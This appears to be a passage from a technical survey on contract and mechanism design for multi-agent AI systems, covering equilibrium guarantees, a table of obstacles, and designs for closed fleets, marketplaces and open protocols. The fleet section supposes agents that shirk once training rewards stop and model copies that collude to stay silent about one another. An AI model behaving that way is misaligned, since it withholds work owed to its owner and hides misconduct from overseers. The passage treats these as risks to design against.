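For larger games, they give an algorithm that finds a contract guaranteeing the principal at least a fixed fraction of the best possible payoff in every equilibrium where agents don't randomize. The fraction does not shrink as the number of agents grows. The algorithm must repeatedly find the set of tasks that maximizes the chance of success minus the tasks' given prices. Feldman (2025) explains in *Combinatorial Contract Design* that a simple greedy search always finds this set for one well-behaved class of rewards, but not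 for all rewards with diminishing returns.

*Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to coarse correlated equilibria. These are patterns of play in which no agent would do better on average by switching to a single fixed choice, and they include the long-run play of no-regret learners. The guarantee still requires diminishing returns, so it does not cover the two-agent contract, where the agents' efforts are complements. Even if the bonuses are doubled from 2.1 to 4.2, "both shirk" remains an equilibrium, because an agent working alone gains only 0.84 from effort that costs 1.

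### Six kinds of guarantee and five obstacles

The table sets these results beside those from earlier sections.

| Kind of guarantee | Unknown objectives | Computation | Collusion | Changing populations | Unused punishments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant-strategy contracts | The designer needs only an upper limit on costs | Each agent compares its own options | Pay for logged work withstands pacts, but second-price auctions do not | Newcomers have the same reason to work | No fines, but the payer needs enough cash |
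| Iterated-dominance schemes | An error of about 2 percent in one cost can break the chain | Designers can check them easily, but agents may not follow long chains | Repeated rounds can bring back other equilibria | At a bonus of 2.1, 8 percent of unresponsive partners is too many | Fines can be small, but so can the bribe that undoes them |
| Nash mechanisms | Agents usually have to know one another's preferences | Bad equilibria can be very hard to find | Two agents may gain by deviating together | Learners may never reach the equilibrium | Some need fines that agents cannot afford |
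| Sequential mechanisms | Each agent must predict the others' later choices | Agents must reason back from the last stage | A pact of silence defeats rewards for reporting | A faulty newcomer can cost an honest partner its fine | The parties may agree to cancel the penalty |
| Steering payments | The mediator must know the payoffs or learn them | Agents need only low regret | The proof assumes that agents learn separately | New agents have to learn again, at the mediator's expense | No fines, but total payments keep growing |
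| Welfare bounds for every equilibrium | The designer need not know the agents' values | Agents need only low regret | Colluders may have high regret, so the bound no longer applies | Some bounds hold if agents adapt quickly | None |

Assuming that agents have low regret helps with computation and turnover but not with collusion. A bidder that agrees to bid 0 so that its partner can win at a low price would often have earned more by competing. It therefore has high regret, and the welfare bounds and steering results, which assume low regret, do not apply to it.

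### A closed fleet with one owner

An owner who trains and runs all the agents can use large training rewards, because they cost her nothing. If each agent in the two-agent contract receives a bonus of 50 for success, an agent gains 9 by working when the other doesn't, and working would remain dominant at any cost of effort below 10. The owner needs to see only whether the project really succeeded, not who worked.

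Large bonuses also speed up learning. When its partner shirks, an agent offered a large bonus needs about 33 trials each of working and shirking to identify the better choice with 95 percent confidence. At a bonus of 5.1, it needs about 70,000 of each.

The owner should first check whether the agents still work once training has ended and the bonuses have stopped. She can pair each new version with a partner that shirks and see whether the new version also shirks on realistic tasks. If it sometimes does, she should limit what the agents can do without approval and update only a small part of the fleet at a time. She should also avoid relying on copies of the same model to report one another, because they may all settle on staying silent.

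### A permissioned marketplace

In a marketplace that identifies every owner, the operator can hold payments in escrow and release them when work passes a check. Paying for checked work suits this setting because it does not require agents to trust or understand each other. If effort is estimated to cost about 1, a payment of 1.2 still covers it when the true cost is nearly 20 percent higher.

The operator should first measure how many fakes the check catches, such as by deliberately submitting some. If each fake costs 0.1 and the check catches fewer than about 24 percent of them, success bonuses of 6 and 2.5 are cheaper than paying for checked work. These bonuses also leave some margin for misjudged costs and unresponsive partners.

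To sell items such as computing time, the operator could use first-price auctions, whose welfare guarantee covers learning agents. It should first find out whether buyers need several items together and, if so, sell those items as a package.

If bidders might collude, the seller can set a minimum price. Suppose two bidders value an item at 10 and 8 and agree that only the first will compete. A minimum price of 7 guarantees the seller 7 instead of almost nothing, but the item will go unsold if every bidder values it at less than 7. Sanctions based on market data can add protection because the operator knows whom to punish.

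### An open protocol

Anyone can enter an open protocol, often under several names, so a designer cannot rely on contracts that assign agents to particular positions. One owner might fill both positions in the two-agent contract, or an outsider might bribe agent 1.

Deposits that an agent loses if someone proves it broke the rules are more useful. If proof is almost certain and the deposit exceeds the gain from cheating, an agent does best by following the rules, whatever the other agents do. Cheating under several names doesn't help, because each name needs its own deposit.

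The designer should first check how much an agent could gain before the proof arrives. Suppose the deposit is 100 and an agent could steal 5 from each job. With 20 jobs open at once, it could steal as much as it would lose, so the protocol should allow at most 19 open jobs per deposit, or delay payment until there has been time to detect an offence.

A charge for crowding, like the one in the two-server example, can also work in an open protocol, because an owner who spreads the same traffic over ten names pays the same total. It works only if the operator measures the traffic accurately and the agents want to avoid one another.

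Some work leaves no proof that strangers can check, such as advice whose quality becomes clear only months later. An open protocol can limit how much a customer spends on such work at once, but a customer who needs stronger protection should use a marketplace that knows who owns each agent.
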